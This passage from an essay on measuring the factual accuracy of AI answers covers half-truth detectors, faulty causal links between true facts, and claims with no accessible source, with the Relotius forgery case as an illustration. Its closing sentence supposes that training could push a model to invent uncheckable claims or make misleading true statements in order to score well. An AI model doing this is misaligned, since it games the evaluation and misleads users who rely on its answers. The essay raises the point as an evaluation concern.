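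To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators redo 100 claims. They got a kappa of 0.619 with their preferred version of the statistic and 0.503 with a more common one. The first version sets chance agreement among four labels at 25%, which implies that the annotators gave the same label about 71% of the time. These figures cover all the labels together. At the dataset's usual rate, the 100 claims would include only six or seven cherry-picking cases, too few to measure agreement on them.

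The agreement figure also excludes the most disputed claims. If the two verdicts on a claim differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it probably removed misleading claims more often than plainly false ones.

### What automatic checkers catch

Recent work on detecting half-truths concerns automatic checkers. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung added a second stage called TRACER to existing fact-checking programs. TRACER separates the evidence a claim reflects from the evidence it leaves out. It then infers the claim's implied message, lists the assumptions behind that message, and checks whether any of the missing evidence undermines them. The original program labelled the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" true because bills had risen.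 TRACER inferred the message that Obama's policies were to blame, found evidence that rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the label to half-true.

The test set has 2,000 claims, of which 406 are half-true. HiSS, a program that splits a claim into smaller ones and checks each in turn, caught 37.9% of the half-true claims (about 154) when it worked alone and 66.8% (about 271) with TRACER. The share of its half-true labels that were right rose only from 53.7% to 55.3%, so the number of claims it wrongly called half-true grew from about 133 to about 219. A person using the labels from HiSS with TRACER would find many more half-truths, but would also have to reject about four false alarms for every five half-truths caught.

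Overall accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.9%, but a program that answered "false" every time would score about 75%, because about 75% of the test claims are false. The evidence also came from PolitiFact's own articles with the verdict removed, so journalists had already found the missing context. The task was easier still for Singamsetty and colleagues' 2023 detector, which reached an F1 of 0.82. Its input included sentences from the fact-checker's justification, where the fact-checker often says outright what is wrong with the claim.

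In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues made the search harder and more realistic. A search program gives their system, RADAR, 20 passages from about 42,000 documents. An AI "Politician" builds the best case for the claim, an AI "Scientist" looks for missing or selective context, and an AI judge decides. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, RADAR scored an F1 of 56.5 out of 100 on half-true claims and 87.6 on false ones. Without the debate, the same model scored 41.5 on half-truths. On AVeriTeC, RADAR's F1 was 85.1 for false claims and only 23.8 for the label that combines conflicting evidence with cherry-picking. Some of the drop comes from that label being rare, and some probably comes from it covering two kinds of claim.

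RADAR also errs in the opposite direction. Tang and colleagues report that the Scientist sometimes raises minor objections to a true claim, which changes the verdict to half-true. In 28 of a sample of 50 mistakes, RADAR lost track of an explicit limit in the claim, such as a date, a percentage range or a particular population. The debt and blood-pressure examples depend on details of this kind.

A newer model shows the same weakness. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading claims rated by PolitiFact were. At the paper's cut-off, the model recognised 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the 201 true and mostly true ones, treating the rest, about 96, as misleading. Some of these flags may be fair, because two-thirds of the 201 were rated Mostly True, which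 by PolitiFact's definition means the claim needs more information.

Other researchers look for half-truths in news articles by comparing each one with other reports from the same days. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, had a language model infer why an article might have left out what others included, which improved F1 by an average of 5.4% on two datasets. Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, had a model write out each missing fact, which improved F1, averaged over the labels, by 2.6 to 2.8 points over the best earlier method of this kind. Their example is an article about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports said that only two officers were on duty and that the crowd had tried to storm government buildings. The datasets label whole articles as real or misinformation and include many plain fabrications, so the gains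 don't show how many literally true articles the systems caught.

### Can "misleading" be a gold label?

Fact-checkers disagree about whether such labels belong in a gold standard. Brooks Jackson, a co-founder of FactCheck.org, criticised rating scales like PolitiFact's as too subjective. PolitiFact's founder concedes part of the point in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), but argues that the ratings are less subjective than critics think because they are based on thorough research and a published method.

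The objection is stronger when the label determines whether a model is marked correct. Readers can infer different things from the same sentence. A statistician who reads "halved the risk" will ask what the risk was, while a frightened patient may conclude that the drug works. A rater who marks sentence 2 as misleading is guessing what other people will believe, and the model's developers can't easily show that the guess is wrong. An inventive rater could also object to nearly any true sentence, because every sentence leaves something out.

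The best reply is to write down the implied claim and check it like any other. For sentence 2, the checker could add "Velorin spares many patients a severe attack" to the list of claims and mark it as not supported. The answer would then have four supported claims out of six, or 67%, and the developers would know which claim they were disputing.

Chan and colleagues propose automating this. A language model would generate the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, a checker would test each one, and the claim's score would be the share that passed. They offer no experiment, and they accept that the model might invent irrelevant conclusions. The scoring is also weak, because a claim with nine harmless conclusions and one dangerous one would still get 90%.

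TRACER's dataset offers some evidence of how far people would agree on a written version of what a claim implies. An AI model drafted an implied message for each claim, and a model then screened the drafts. Two people reviewed 100 drafts and confirmed 94 of the 95 that the screening had judged plausible. But "plausible" meant only that the message didn't contradict the claim, and the drafts drew on PolitiFact's own rulings. So the reviewers agreed that the messages were acceptable, which is much easier than writing the same message independently. A stricter test would have several people write down what a sentence implies before seeing anyone else's version.

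Researchers could also avoid guessing by measuring what readers believe. They might show sentence 2 to 200 people, show another 200 the same sentence with the two rates added, and ask both groups how many patients in 100 avoid a severe attack because of Velorin. The right answer is one. If $b$ is the share of a group that gives a seriously wrong answer, the damage done by the wording is

$$M = b_{\text{original}} - b_{\text{with rates}}$$

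Subtracting the second group removes people who would have misunderstood any version. Someone still has to decide which answers are seriously wrong and how large $M$ must be to count, but others can inspect those decisions, which apply equally to every text. The main drawback is cost, since using 400 readers for one sentence would far exceed the budgets of most gold standards.

AI models can stand in for human readers at lower cost. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, simulated one reading of a news story from its headline and picture and another from the full context, then looked for cases where the two differed. Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, in *TruthTrap*, paired factual questions with true but misleading hints to test whether the hints lead a model to answer incorrectly. Neither method shows what people would believe unless researchers also compare the models' responses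 with those of human readers.

Writing the claim down is most justified when readers draw different conclusions that are all wrong in the same way. One patient may take sentence 2 to mean that Velorin spares 50 people in 100, and another may think it spares 10, but both numbers are far above the true figure of one. There are also definite answers to whether the debt fell over the politician's whole term and what the drug reviewer thought. In these cases, a gold label of "misleading" can be about as reliable as a label of "false".

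The sceptics are right about some other cases. *The Missing Parts* illustrates its method with a claim that unemployment at a 50-year low shows that a government's policies are working, when many of the new jobs were part-time or lacked benefits. Whether that claim is misleading depends on what counts as a successful policy, and writing down the implied message doesn't resolve that disagreement. The blood-pressure example can't be settled either, because there is too little evidence, and the right label for the Klitschko claim depends on the reader. Choosing between Mostly True and Half True is also a judgement of degree, which evidence can't fully decide.

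AI answers are easier to label than political slogans in one respect, because they respond to a question. Whether an answer misleads depends largely on that question, as it does with omissions. "Halved the risk" misleads a patient who asks whether Velorin is worth taking, but not a student who asks for the trial's headline result. If a gold standard stores the question and the reader's purpose with each answer, raters can settle many disputes that they can't settle from the sentence alone. Its builders could keep the remaining disputed items, publish the competing implied claims and leave those items out of the main score, which would at least show how many there were.

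## Faulty reasoning between correct facts

Sentence 2 of the Velorin answer misleads because it leaves out a number. Sentence 3 correctly reports that patients who took the drug for the full year had fewer attacks than those who stopped early, but then uses "so" to introduce a conclusion that this comparison doesn't support.

Linking claims like this one can be false even when every fact they connect is true. Five kinds matter most to a checker:

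- Cause: "Her attacks stopped because she took Velorin."
- Inference: the "so" in sentence 3, which presents one fact as evidence for another.
- Order in time: "Her attacks stopped after she started Velorin."
- Comparison: "Velorin works better than older drugs", when the figures come from trials of very different patients.
- Merging: a text attaches facts about two things to one of them, for example by giving Velorin the approval date of a drug with a similar name.

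A text can state a link between facts or imply it just by putting one event before another. AI models can easily invent such links. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a summary can add a plausible but unsupported cause to a reported event while getting every name right.

### The "so" in sentence 3

Suppose 1,000 patients start Velorin, and staying on it makes no difference to how many attacks they have. Of these, 800 have four attacks a year and 200 have twelve. Half of the second group stop taking the drug, and nobody else does. The 900 who stay on it average (800 × 4 + 100 × 12) / 900 ≈ 4.9 attacks a year, and the 100 who stop average 12. The comparison in sentence 3 is true of these patients, but only because those who stopped were all having frequent attacks.

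The Coronary Drug Project tested the cholesterol drug clofibrate on men who had survived a heart attack. In 1980 its researchers reported that about 15% of the men who took most of their clofibrate died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took less. This difference doesn't show that clofibrate worked, because the placebo group had a similar one, with deaths of 15% among men who took most of their capsules and 28% among those who took less.

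What a list of claims does with sentence 3 depends on how much of it the splitter keeps.

| What the list contains from sentence 3 | Verdict on the added claim | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison only | None added | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| The comparison, and "Staying on Velorin prevents attacks" | Supported | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| The comparison, and "Staying on Velorin prevents attacks" | Not supported | 4 of 6 (67%) |
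| The comparison, and "The comparison shows that staying on Velorin prevents attacks" | Not supported | 4 of 6 (67%) |

If the splitter drops everything after "so", the faulty inference disappears before anyone checks it. If it keeps the conclusion as a claim of its own, the checker will search for evidence that Velorin prevents attacks and find the trial in which it halved the risk of a severe one. A hurried checker may well mark the claim as supported, and the answer then scores higher than it would have without the bad inference. (The trial compared Velorin with a placebo. It didn't compare staying on the drug with stopping.)

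Only the last version lists the inference itself. That inference would fail even if a later trial proved that staying on Velorin helps, because the comparison in sentence 3 still wouldn't show it.

### Why the score ignores order

The share of supported claims is an average of verdicts that each depend on one claim alone, so two texts with the same claims in different orders get the same score. For example, "Maria started taking Velorin. Her attacks stopped." and "Maria's attacks stopped. She started taking Velorin." both split into the same two claims. If both events happened, both texts score 100%, even though at most one has the order right and only the first gives Maria a reason to credit the drug.

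Splitting the text into smaller claims or giving some claims more weight doesn't fix this. The score can change only if some item on the list concerns two facts at once, such as "Maria's attacks stopped after she started taking Velorin".

### Reordered stories

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the benchmark MontageLie to exploit this weakness. GPT-4o mini broke summaries of television episodes and books into chronological lists of events. A program shuffled each list, and the model wrote a new summary from it, adding one event at a time as though each followed the last. In one original summary, Mike's violence towards Amy came before their breakup and her outing with another man, John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

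The difficulty increases as fewer pairs of events are in the wrong order. The share of reversed pairs is 80 to 90% at the easy level, 55 to 65% at medium, 30 to 40% at hard and 5 to 15% at extreme. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so an extreme version reverses three to six of them. The benchmark has 1,303 instances, each with a correct summary, four reordered ones and a paraphrase of each.

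The researchers used AUC-ROC to measure how well automatic evaluators separated correct summaries from reordered ones. AUC-ROC is the chance that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen correct summary a higher score than a randomly chosen reordered one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 50 and a perfect evaluator 100.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
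| FActScore (atomic claims) | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore (separate sentences) | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore (claims and event order) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore performed at chance, as the formula predicts. The best existing evaluator, GPT-4o mini comparing the whole summary with the source, scored only 64.2.

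DoveScore, the researchers' own method, separates events from facts that have no place in time, such as a person's job, and checks each one. It then calculates the share of pairs of correct events whose order in the summary matches their order in the source, and multiplies the score for events by that share. DoveScore beat the best existing piece-by-piece checking method by more than 8 points, but it beat GPT-4o mini reading the whole text by only one point.

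The extreme level shows a weakness in the design. With three of 45 pairs reversed, the order score is still 93%, so DoveScore deducts very little. Yet one reversed pair is enough to shift the blame for Mike's violence. DoveScore counts the reversed pairs without weighting them by the harm they do. Checking order also can't catch the problem in sentence 3 of the Velorin answer, because the events there are in the correct order.

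These are all automatic evaluators from 2025 or earlier, running on models that are now well behind the best. The only human evidence is a quality check in which two people, one of them an author of the paper, compared 200 reordered summaries with the originals. They found that the meaning had changed in 96 to 100% of them, depending on the level. So people can see the change when they have both versions in front of them, but this doesn't show whether a rater working through a list of claims would notice it.

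### Newer automatic results

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 519 texts, most with one planted error, and asked them to name the error's type. Some errors reversed the cause and effect or the order of two events. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, identified 16.7% of these, GPT-4o 3.3% and OpenAI's o3 none. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about 30 such texts. Models got no credit for noticing an error but naming the wrong type, so the figures understate how often they noticed one. GPT-5 also often raised false alarms, recognising only 41% of the unaltered texts as free of errors.

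The researchers trained two small checkers, which identified 87% and 89% of the reversed links. The training data contained errors made by the same method, which probably explains much of the checkers' advantage. On FRANK, a set of summaries with human-labelled errors, the better of the two scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%.

It is less clear how often current models make such mistakes unprompted. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines, with a verbatim quotation for each claim. An AI judge looked for claims that presented an association as a cause. It found 12 among roughly 7,000 claims with quotations, ranging from none to five per model. The setting was favourable, because the models were given the relevant guideline text. The judge also gave each faulty claim only one label, so some invented causes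 may have been counted among the far more numerous "unsupported additions". Still, the result is a reason not to assume that false causes are widespread.

### Two people in one biography

Merging facts about different people was the first of these faults that researchers measured in the claim-by-claim score. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, gave AI models passages about people with the same name, and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football. The biography describes no real person, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim.

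Under the remedy, D-FActScore, the checker first reads the paragraph and decides how many different people a reader would think it describes, then matches each apparent person to one Wikipedia page. That page must support every fact about the person. Three hired annotators scored 300 paragraphs with both this method and the original.

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts grouped by person |
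|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

About one in six claims in Llama's biographies passed when the annotators judged the claim alone but failed when they judged it as part of a person's life. Llama beat Tulu by the first method but lost by the second. Llama copied sentences from the passages more accurately, while Tulu was better at keeping people with the same name apart.

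This is the closest any of these studies comes to a test of human raters. The annotators weren't careless when they passed the merged facts, since the original method asks only whether Wikipedia supports each one. Nobody has yet given raters a list of claims from texts with planted false links and counted how many they let through. (The planted analysis errors in the DeepFact study each sat inside a single sentence.)

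Grouping facts by person helps only with errors that merge different people. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true but the "because" is false, and Chiang and Lee left this kind of error for future work.

### Putting context back into claims

Most repairs keep the list of claims but write some of the lost context back into each one. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost. Four annotators examined 451 claims that the splitter from SAFE, the web-searching checker, had taken from AI answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the splitter left out the condition. On average, the list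 for each answer contained 24.5 claims and lacked 1.24 links of time or cause.

In a second set of answers, annotators restored the missing context to incomplete claims, and this changed the verdict on 24.9% of them. Fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted, so the incomplete versions had made the models look more accurate than they were. The researchers chose these answers because the splitter handled them badly, so the effect on ordinary answers would be smaller.

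Adding context to a claim can cause a checker to reject it even when its main point is right. Gunjal and Durrett propose that a claim should make sense alone and add as little as possible to achieve that. They call such a claim a molecular fact. In their example of adding too much, "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source confirms the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the claim.

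The study tested two ways of adding context and found this problem in about 10% of claims under the looser method and 2% under the stricter one. It takes 6% as typical. At that rate, about 60% of answers with 15 claims would contain at least one misplaced error, if the errors are independent.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* tests whether a claim has enough context by comparing verdicts. An AI model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker gathers evidence for each version separately. The missing context matters only if the verdicts differ. For example, the claim that John Smith supports government regulations might come from a report on a podcast about electric cars. The checker may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of health care and judge the claim contradicted, although the original sentence was correct.

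The test can work on sentence 3 only if the splitter has kept the conclusion, because otherwise there is nothing to rewrite. "Staying on Velorin prevents attacks" may pass because the trial supports it, but the fuller version, which adds that the comparison shows this, should fail. That mismatch reveals the faulty inference.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but stores it separately. Each fact has a core of subject, relation and object, such as France having a population of 64.5 million, and optional qualifiers, such as the year or the exclusion of overseas departments. A qualifier can also record a cause or a sequence. The checker sees the whole fact and marks which parts are wrong. The core and each qualifier are scored separately, so an answer with the right population and the wrong year gets half credit instead of none. For sentence 3, the core would be that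 staying on Velorin prevents attacks, and the qualifier would be the comparison offered as the reason. A checker could reject the comparison without rejecting the core.

TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that the method counts facts sensibly, but it doesn't show whether the links between facts are sound. The annotators didn't judge those links either, since the human scores were the share of atomic facts that were supported.

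### What each kind of check costs

The easiest way to catch a false link is to list it as a separate item. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to list the causal, temporal and comparison relations in a sentence before splitting it. Liu and colleagues' VeriFact method has three models look for missing links and adds each one as an extra claim. This cut the missing links from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. It takes several passes by AI models but gives the checker only one or two more items to judge.

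The extra item helps only if the checker judges the link as well as the conclusion. The rules in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compare the relation in a claim with the one in the evidence, counting matching relations as support and opposite relations as a mismatch. They would catch a reversed cause but would probably accept sentence 3, because the trial also reports that Velorin prevents attacks.

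Links that a text implies only through the order of its claims are harder to list, because 25 claims form 300 pairs and nobody will check them all. A single false link also lowers the score of a 25-claim answer by only about four points, which is a good reason to report link errors separately from the main score.

Checking the whole text against the source avoids the information loss caused by splitting it, and is the natural way to catch merged people and reversed events. It also works well for short claims when the evidence is supplied. When the TriQua researchers gave their main model such claims whole, it scored slightly higher (an F1 of 86.2) than with TriQua (85.9). A smaller model scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua. The researchers found that splitting made the checker too strict, because it rejected the whole claim if it rejected any part.

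A single verdict on a whole text is less reliable when the text is long, as the MontageLie results show. It also doesn't locate the fault, and the benchmark's sources average 4,200 words, or about 17 minutes of reading. *ElementCheck* (2026) is a compromise that keeps the original sentences and checks each one in more or less depth depending on its complexity.

The third option is to check the argument step by step. The checker writes down the reasons and the conclusion, then asks what else could explain the reasons. For sentence 3, the checker would ask why some patients stopped. This is the most reliable way to catch the faulty "so", because the checker can see the fault without finding a source that mentions it. It is also the slowest, and it needs someone who knows how such comparisons go wrong.

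*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this. One AI agent splits a claim and records how the parts connect ("and", "or", "if", or a causal link). Four others, including a "Causal Skeptic" that looks at timing and cause, judge each part, and a program combines their verdicts according to those connections. Simpler classifiers trained on the same kind of political claims scored better, and the system often declined to judge.

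Combining separate verdicts by logic can also miss faulty reasoning, because in standard logic "if A then B" is true whenever A and B are both true. A program that applied this rule would pass the sentence about Mount Fuji.

A sensible approach is to read the whole text once for order and identity, list the links stated in words, and check step by step only the links that a reader would act on. Sentence 3 clearly needs the step-by-step check, because it might lead a patient whose attacks continue to stay on Velorin for months.

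### Is an inference a matter of opinion?

Whether a text merges two people or puts events in the wrong order is a matter of fact. Dick Hanley the swimmer did not die in 1970, and Amy's outing either came before the violence or it didn't. A developer whose model loses marks for "so" may object that the date of an approval is a fact, while reasonable people differ on the strength of an argument, but that objection doesn't hold for these two kinds of error. Chiang and Lee report that their annotators also agreed closely on how many people a paragraph seemed to describe, which sounds more subjective.

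The objection has more force for causes and inferences, but some of it comes from asking the wrong question. People may dispute for years whether staying on Velorin prevents attacks, but whether this comparison shows it is a much narrower question, which anyone who knows why the patients stopped can answer. In a similar task reported by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently labelled 70 claims by how fully the attached quotations supported them, and they agreed very closely (kappa = 0.853). Both had co-written the paper and were comparing short passages, so other raters judging longer arguments would probably agree less.

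A checker who rejects an inference should have to name a specific rival explanation that the text doesn't rule out. One example is "Patients stopped because the drug wasn't working," which the developer can dispute by producing the reasons patients gave for stopping. If checkers instead rejected every inference whose conclusion could conceivably be false, they would reject nearly all of medicine, including the link between smoking and lung cancer, which researchers established without randomly assigning anyone to smoke.

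This rule won't settle every case. For example, a large observational study may have adjusted for the obvious rival explanations while specialists still disagree about the remaining ones, and the gold label should then record the disagreement. But sentence 3 compares two self-selected groups and adjusts for nothing, so "the conclusion doesn't follow from the reason given" is as firm a label as most of those already used for dates and numbers.

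## Claims with no accessible source

A checker can reject the "so" in sentence 3 of the Velorin answer by asking why some patients stopped early. Reasoning alone can't settle sentence 4, "The maker's internal tests found no effect on the liver," because the checker needs evidence and can't access any. The claim is therefore labeled "No evidence for or against" in the list of claims. This label describes only the result of the search, so the claim could still be true or false.

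### Why a search comes back empty

Sentence 4 could get this result in at least six ways.

| Why the checker finds no source | How it could happen with sentence 4 | What the empty search suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | A company scientist looked at some liver readings and never wrote them up | Almost nothing |
| The record is private | The report is in the company's files | Little, though a company has good reason to publish a clean result |
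| The record is paywalled or deleted | The maker described the tests on a web page and later took it down | Little, until someone has tried a library or a web archive |
| The claim is too new | The maker announced the result this morning | Nothing today, but a good deal if reliable sources are still silent in six months |
| Only unreliable sites mention it | Online shops that sell Velorin mention the tests, and nobody else does | Something against it, because better sources usually cover drug safety |
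| It needs expert synthesis | The readings lie scattered through a 900-page filing that only a toxicologist could interpret | Almost nothing, because the evidence exists but the checker can't use it |

Claims of the last kind are probably common in AI answers that go beyond simple biographies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, examined GPT-4o claims that an automatic checker had failed to support with search results. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, and none contradicted the claim. Another was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which a person could judge only by drawing on many documents.

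How much an empty search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{nothing found})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose the checker starts out 80% confident in each sentence of the Velorin answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. Regulators publish their approvals, so a search might miss a real 2019 approval only 2% of the time, and it would always come back empty if there had been none. An empty search then cuts the odds to 0.08 to 1, which lowers the checker's confidence to about 7%. For the liver tests, suppose a search finds nothing 70% of the time if the result was clean and 95% of the time if it wasn't, because companies are more willing to publish good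 news. An empty search then lowers the checker's confidence only from 80% to about 75%.

That starting figure of 80% is too high for an AI system. A reporter might have seen the company's files, but a chatbot normally has no access to them. If the report never left the company, a claim about its result in an AI answer either came from something public or was made up. There are exceptions, such as a page that was online when the developers collected the training data, or a document that the user uploaded. But a private or unrecorded fact is more suspicious in an AI answer than in the work of a person who could have witnessed it.

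Programs that decide which claims are worth checking usually look only at the wording. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) argue in *ContextClaim* that these programs should also look at what outside information exists. Their system retrieves Wikipedia text about the people and events in a claim before deciding, which helped in several of their tests, though by varying amounts. One of their examples is "I'm a nurse and Lindsey Graham got a vaccine before me." Wikipedia can confirm that Graham is a real US senator, but not that an anonymous writer is a nurse or when the writer was vaccinated, so half of the sentence still has no accessible source.

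### Things that pass for support

If sentence 4 ended with a reference to "Internal Safety Report 14 (2018)", it would look better supported, and a hurried checker might pass it. But nobody outside the company can open the report, and an invented reference would look exactly the same. Huang and colleagues list invented references and misattributed citations among the mistakes that AI research agents make. The checker should treat "this report exists" and "this report found no effect" as separate claims. A regulator's index might confirm that the report exists, but not its result.

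Several pages that copy one another can also look like independent support. Suppose a typical health site would repeat a true claim about Velorin 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Finding the claim on one site multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. Finding it on five sites that each checked it independently would multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. If all five copied the maker's press release, the factor is still 4. Copying is one likely reason why searching online can raise people's belief in false news. Checkers can look for signs of it, such as identical phrases, or five articles that contain no details beyond those in the press release.

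### Three ways to count them

Suppose a set of AI answers contains 100 claims. Checkers correctly confirm 80 and refute 5. They find no source for the other 15, of which 6 are false. The true error rate is 11%, but the checkers don't know which of the 15 are false, so the rate they report depends on how they count them.

| Treatment of no-source claims | Calculation | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
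| Count them as false | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Drop them | 5 of 85 | 5.9% |
| Count them as true | 5 of 100 | 5% |

All three figures are off by more than five points. Counting no-source claims as false is more accurate than counting them as true only if more than half of them are false. Even dropping them assumes that they are false as often as the claims the checkers could settle. That rate is about 6% here, but 6 of the 15 no-source claims, or 40%, are false.

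The measured error rate can vary widely depending on how inconclusive claims are counted. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from AI answers using up to ten search results per claim. The annotators marked 176 claims as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. The error rate is 45% if inconclusive claims count as false, 4.9% if they are excluded and 2.8% if they count as true.

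Song and colleagues found so few contradicted claims that they merged them with the inconclusive ones under a single label, "unsupported". In their sample, that label covers 15 inconclusive claims for every contradicted one. A reader who sees that 45% of claims were unsupported could easily conclude that 45% were wrong. The researchers warn that it's hard to tell whether an unsupported claim was made up.

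Jain and colleagues also merged their labels, so a true but obscure sentence can get the same gold label as a false one. They scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer whatever the gold label was, so a rater who found no evidence would do better by guessing than by choosing that option. Huang and colleagues had separate labels for contradictory and inconclusive sentences, but merged them when they scored automatic checkers. One inconclusive part was enough to make a whole sentence inconclusive. They also told their experts to write questions that public literature could answer, so their reports probably contain fewer claims with no accessible source than ordinary AI text.

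VeriScore, an automatic method, seems at first to take the second approach, because it checks only verifiable claims. Such a claim describes one event or state, includes the details needed to identify it, and could be settled by reliable external sources, a definition that *VeriFastScore* (2025) repeats. VeriScore ignores opinions, advice and fiction. Song and colleagues built it partly because the older SAFE method extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search could settle.

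But this filter is applied to the answer's text before any search. Sentence 4 of the Velorin answer describes a specific event, so it would probably pass the filter, and VeriScore would then mark it unsupported when the search found nothing. A claim about a company's unpublished tests therefore counts as an error, while a claim about somebody's grandfather is left out of the score, although a checker has no better access to one than to the other. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still runs VeriScore on GPT-5 and divides supported claims by extracted claims, so extracted claims with no accessible source count against the model.

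### Failed searches that look like false claims

Whether a claim has an accessible source also depends on how hard the checker looks. Huang and colleagues compared automatic checkers on the test claims from their research reports, scoring them against the labels their experts reached after three rounds of auditing. The checkers in the table all ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Precision is the share of a checker's "supported" verdicts that match the expert label, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker marked as supported.

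| Automatic checker | What it reads | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Search snippets | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | Search snippets | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| Factcheck-GPT | Search snippets | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% |
| FIRE | Search snippets | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | Results of repeated searches | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Whole documents, with follow-up questions | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

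The programs that read snippets often defaulted to "unsupported" when their search failed. VeriScore rejected 63% of the claims that experts labeled supported. About six in ten test claims have that label, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as any of the four that read snippets. Their precision was higher than their recall, but it was not high.

GPT-Researcher made the opposite error. Judging by its precision and recall, it accepted roughly three-quarters of the claims it should have rejected, because it treated sources on the same topic as support. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, did much better by reading whole documents and asking follow-up questions about details. It cost $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher and almost nothing for the snippet readers. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5, released in August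 2025.

The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because versions of it were the AI checkers in two of the three audit rounds that produced the labels. But this would not explain why the same language model recognised 88% of supported claims when given whole documents and 37 to 58% when given snippets. Many claims that a program reading snippets would report as having no source do have one, on a page it didn't open. People who work from excerpts have a milder form of the same problem, as in the study by Irons and colleagues.

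### The reports of Claas Relotius

Magazine fact-checkers have long had to decide what to do with claims they can't look up. In December 2018 the German news magazine Der Spiegel disclosed that Claas Relotius, a reporter who had won about 40 awards, had invented material in many of his stories. The magazine had about 50 people who checked texts before publication, more than any other magazine in Germany. They worked without AI help, so the case doesn't indicate error rates in assisted verification. But Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the report of the magazine's inquiry, describes in unusual detail how the inventions got past them.

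When a point was unverifiable or contradictory, Relotius often backed it with his own observation or with files he claimed to have seen on the spot. He had checkers look into minor questions and told them not to bother with others, saying he had the information from the local police. The magazine's rules also required less checking of descriptions of places and social settings in reportage. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, his stories contained unusually perfect details that nobody would normally record, such as the Tom Petty song playing in an embattled abortion clinic.

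The magazine in effect treated these claims as true. In November 2018, Juan Moreno, a colleague who had become suspicious, warned the checker responsible. The checker replied that his job was to verify the text in the normal way and that otherwise he had to believe the author.

The blog post *advice for der spiegel* quotes an explanation from the magazine that traced the problem to on-the-ground reporting, where editors rely on trust in the reporter. The inquiry, however, found that the checker had also missed many errors he could have caught, and that noticing them all might have changed his view of the stories. An author whose checkable claims often fail deserves less trust on the uncheckable ones. Passing those checks doesn't make the uncheckable claims trustworthy, though, because a careful forger gets the checkable facts right and invents the ones nobody can check. A score that leaves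 out claims with no accessible source would miss all of that forger's inventions. Training could push a model toward such inventions, as it could toward misleading true statements.

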